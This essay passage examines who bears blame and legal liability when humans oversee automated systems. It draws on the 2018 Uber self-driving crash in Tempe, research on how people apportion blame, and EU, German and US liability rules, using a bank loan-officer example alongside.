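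Her claim is about whom the public blames, not who is legally liable, and she gives a counterexample. In the 1980s the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, gave patients massive overdoses while its screen indicated that it had delivered no dose. The technicians had entered the last commands, but newspapers blamed the computer. The technicians could not have known about the fault, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiries had traced it to the manufacturer. Acting last therefore doesn't seem to be enough to attract blame. The person must also appear to have had a chance to prevent the harm.

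### The Uber crash in Tempe

The safety driver of Uber's test car did have such a chance. The fullest account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents. On the evening of 18 March 2018, Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car, a modified Volvo, was driving itself towards her at about 45 miles per hour.

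| Seconds before impact | The car | The driver |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Travels at 44 mph | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switches between "other" and "vehicle" | Still looking down |
| 2.6 | Classifies her as a bicycle | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Classifies her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Still looking down |
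| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and begins a one-second pause | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Continues the pause | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds a warning and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Turns the wheel |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because its designers had not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of her movement. It therefore kept treating her as stationary, or as something travelling along the next lane, while she walked into the car's path.

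Uber had programmed the one-second pause because it feared that false alarms would make the car swerve or brake violently. During the pause, the software held back emergency braking and gave no warning. Even afterwards, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could prevent a collision, not just reduce its severity.

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. After the crash, Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed at impact to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so these results may be optimistic.

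### The driver's fault and the company's

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automated system. The street was lit, and nothing blocked her view of Herzberg during the last 5.6 seconds. An attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The driver had spent 34% of the time the car was moving looking down towards the centre console, and her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, and its training covered jaywalking pedestrians. She had completed the route in autonomous mode 73 times, and investigators ruled out fatigue and drugs as factors.

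The NTSB also named several failures by Uber as contributing causes, including poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers. Until autumn 2017 the company had put two people in each car. It then gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the drivers, but managers rarely checked the recordings. In the checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018, they found 18 drivers breaking the rule against using phones. Yet the NTSB found no evidence that anyone had looked at this driver's recordings before the crash.

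Herzberg would probably have survived if either the driver had watched the road or the Volvo's brakes had stayed active. The two faults are not equally excusable. The driver's task was dull enough to strain the self-control that Sterz and colleagues require of an overseer, and the NTSB calls prolonged distraction a typical effect of complacency about automation. But if the driver was watching a show, she did far more than let her mind wander.

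The design also determined how much a distracted driver could still do. In Volvo's simulation, its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact, when Herzberg was about 50 metres away. A driver who took 1.5 seconds to react (an assumed figure) would have had about 20 metres left, slightly less than the 22 metres or so the car needed to stop at the braking rate the police estimated. The actual warning came when the car was less than four metres from her.

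### Who paid for the crash

The NTSB does not assign legal blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in civil claims for damages. County prosecutors had to decide whether to bring criminal charges. The office responsible for Tempe had previously worked with Uber, so it passed the case to another county. Polk (2019), that county's attorney, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". She gave no reasons, but recommended that an expert establish what the person in the driver's seat would or should have seen.

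Prosecutors charged the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that she pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years' supervised probation. The prosecutor told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only". Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because a crash was bound to happen once the company put her in the car without a second employee. Because she pleaded guilty, no jury weighed the two arguments.

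Criminal responsibility fell only on the person who could act last. Uber faced no criminal charge, but it quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona's governor stopped its tests in the state.

Elish, who wrote before the final accident report, presents the driver as a possible moral crumple zone. The term seems to fit only in part. The driver had far more control than it suggests, since looking up a few seconds earlier would probably have prevented the death. But she was the only person prosecutors charged, although several of her employer's decisions had contributed to the death.

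### How people divide the blame

The public may also tend to blame the human. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) examined cases in which a car killed a pedestrian while a primary and a secondary driver shared control. In the Uber car, the software was the primary driver and the human was the secondary one. When a human and a machine shared control and both made errors, people assigned less blame and responsibility to the machine.

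Awad and colleagues conclude that the public may react too weakly to faulty AI in cars. This worries them particularly in the United States, where juries decide compensation claims, because jurors who blame the AI too little would give manufacturers less reason to fix it. They suggest that federal safety laws may be needed instead.

Jurors hear much more evidence than people judging a short description, so they may not share this leniency. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a fatal crash in which a driver using Tesla's Autopilot looked away from the road to find a dropped phone. The jury found the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. The driver's larger share is consistent with the research, but the jury did not treat Tesla leniently. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, most of it in punitive damages.

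### Whether more human steps blur responsibility

Chiodo and colleagues concede that asking repeated questions makes a process easier to explain but also makes it harder to say who is responsible for its result. They consider this trade-off unavoidable. A refusal is clearly the loan officer's when the officer gives a single answer at the end, but after ten questions it depends on ten answers and the calculations between them.

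The trade-off is less severe if the bank records each question and answer, what was on the screen and which version of the software was running. An auditor can then change one answer, run the software again and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Ten fixed yes-or-no questions have only 1,024 combinations of answers, so the auditor could test them all.

Some cases would remain unclear. The earlier program approves a loan if at least two of three answers are "yes". If three different employees each give one answer and all say "no", changing any single answer still produces a refusal, so each employee can truthfully say that their own answer made no difference. The auditor also can't determine the outcome if a changed answer leads to a new question, because nobody knows how the officer would have replied. Even when one answer clearly caused the refusal, the log may not show whether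 the officer was careless or had only 45 seconds to think.

The Uber crash shows that explaining an accident can depend heavily on what the system recorded. The car logged its classifications to a tenth of a second, so investigators could explain the software's part in detail. The driver told them she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but recorded data showed she had not touched it for about 19 minutes.

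The records did not show which phone she was looking at, because it was outside the camera's view. In 2023 her lawyers said that she had been reading a work messaging program on a company phone on her knee, while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. If that was true, her job had contributed to the distraction, and Uber would bear more of the responsibility.

An organisation or a lawmaker can also decide in advance who will answer for the whole process. American aviation rules make the pilot in command "directly responsible" for the aircraft, and Elish reports that courts have consistently upheld this. The rule makes responsibility easy to assign however many computers are involved, but it can also make the pilot a crumple zone, blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over.

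### Moving liability to the people who design the system

In *Humans Outside the Loop* (2024), the American law professor Charlotte Tschider proposes shifting the focus of liability from the human in the loop to the people who select the data and then train and test an AI system. She argues that they make the important choices long before anyone uses the product. Yet injured people often struggle to win compensation from the companies that made those choices, partly because contracts limit the companies' liability.

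The Uber case partly supports her. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency and worked with Volvo to decide which system's braking command should take priority, so that the Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. A safety driver could not have made these changes. If the law makes the company that can redesign the product pay for accidents, that company has a reason to look for such solutions before a fatal crash.

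One objection is that users also control how a system behaves in practice. A software company might sell the bank a sound credit model and warn that it is unreliable for the self-employed. If the bank uses it for them anyway, sets the cut-off at 10% and gives its officers 45 seconds per file, the bank has contributed more than the supplier to the rejection of the electrician's application. Making the supplier pay would give the bank little reason to change these practices. Uber both designed and operated its test cars, so this question did not arise in its case.

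It seems better to hold each party liable for the choices it controlled. The supplier would answer for a defect or a missing warning, the bank for unsuitable use and for giving its staff too little time, and the officer for ignoring a mistake that someone in that position could reasonably have caught. Court cases would be more complicated than under a rule that holds one party responsible, and an applicant might not know whom to sue. The law could let her claim the full amount from any one liable party and leave the parties to divide it among themselves.

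### Liability rules that depend on a chance to intervene

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, a manufacturer remains fully liable to a person physically injured by a defective product, even if someone else's action or failure to act contributed to the injury. If a defective car hit a pedestrian, the manufacturer could not reduce her compensation by pointing out that a safety driver should have braked. The directive treats software as a product and covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026.

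Courts may, however, reduce the compensation if the injured person was also at fault. A driver who was hurt after ignoring the road could receive less, as could a pedestrian who crossed where she shouldn't have. The same failure to intervene can therefore affect compensation greatly or not at all, depending on who was injured.

German road traffic law has a more direct rule. A driver using an approved automated driving function may look away from the road, but must stay alert enough to take over when the system asks, or when it is obvious that the system can no longer be used as intended. Whether the driver has broken this duty depends partly on whether a warning or another clear sign came in time to act on it. The Arizona provisions that the NTSB cites, which were in force at the time of the Uber crash, made no such allowance. They required drivers to take due care to avoid pedestrians and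 barred them from watching video while driving.

None of these rules would help the electrician, whose loss is purely financial. The European Commission withdrew its proposal for an AI Liability Directive in 2025, so a claim that the bank or its supplier was careless would depend mainly on national law. She can claim compensation from the bank under Article 82 of the GDPR for damage caused by a breach of the regulation.

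The loan officer's role still matters to that claim. If the officer's involvement was not meaningful and no exception applied, the bank may owe her compensation for an unlawful automated decision. If it was meaningful, she would need to find another breach, such as the use of inaccurate income data. Meaningful involvement by the officer can therefore protect the bank from liability.
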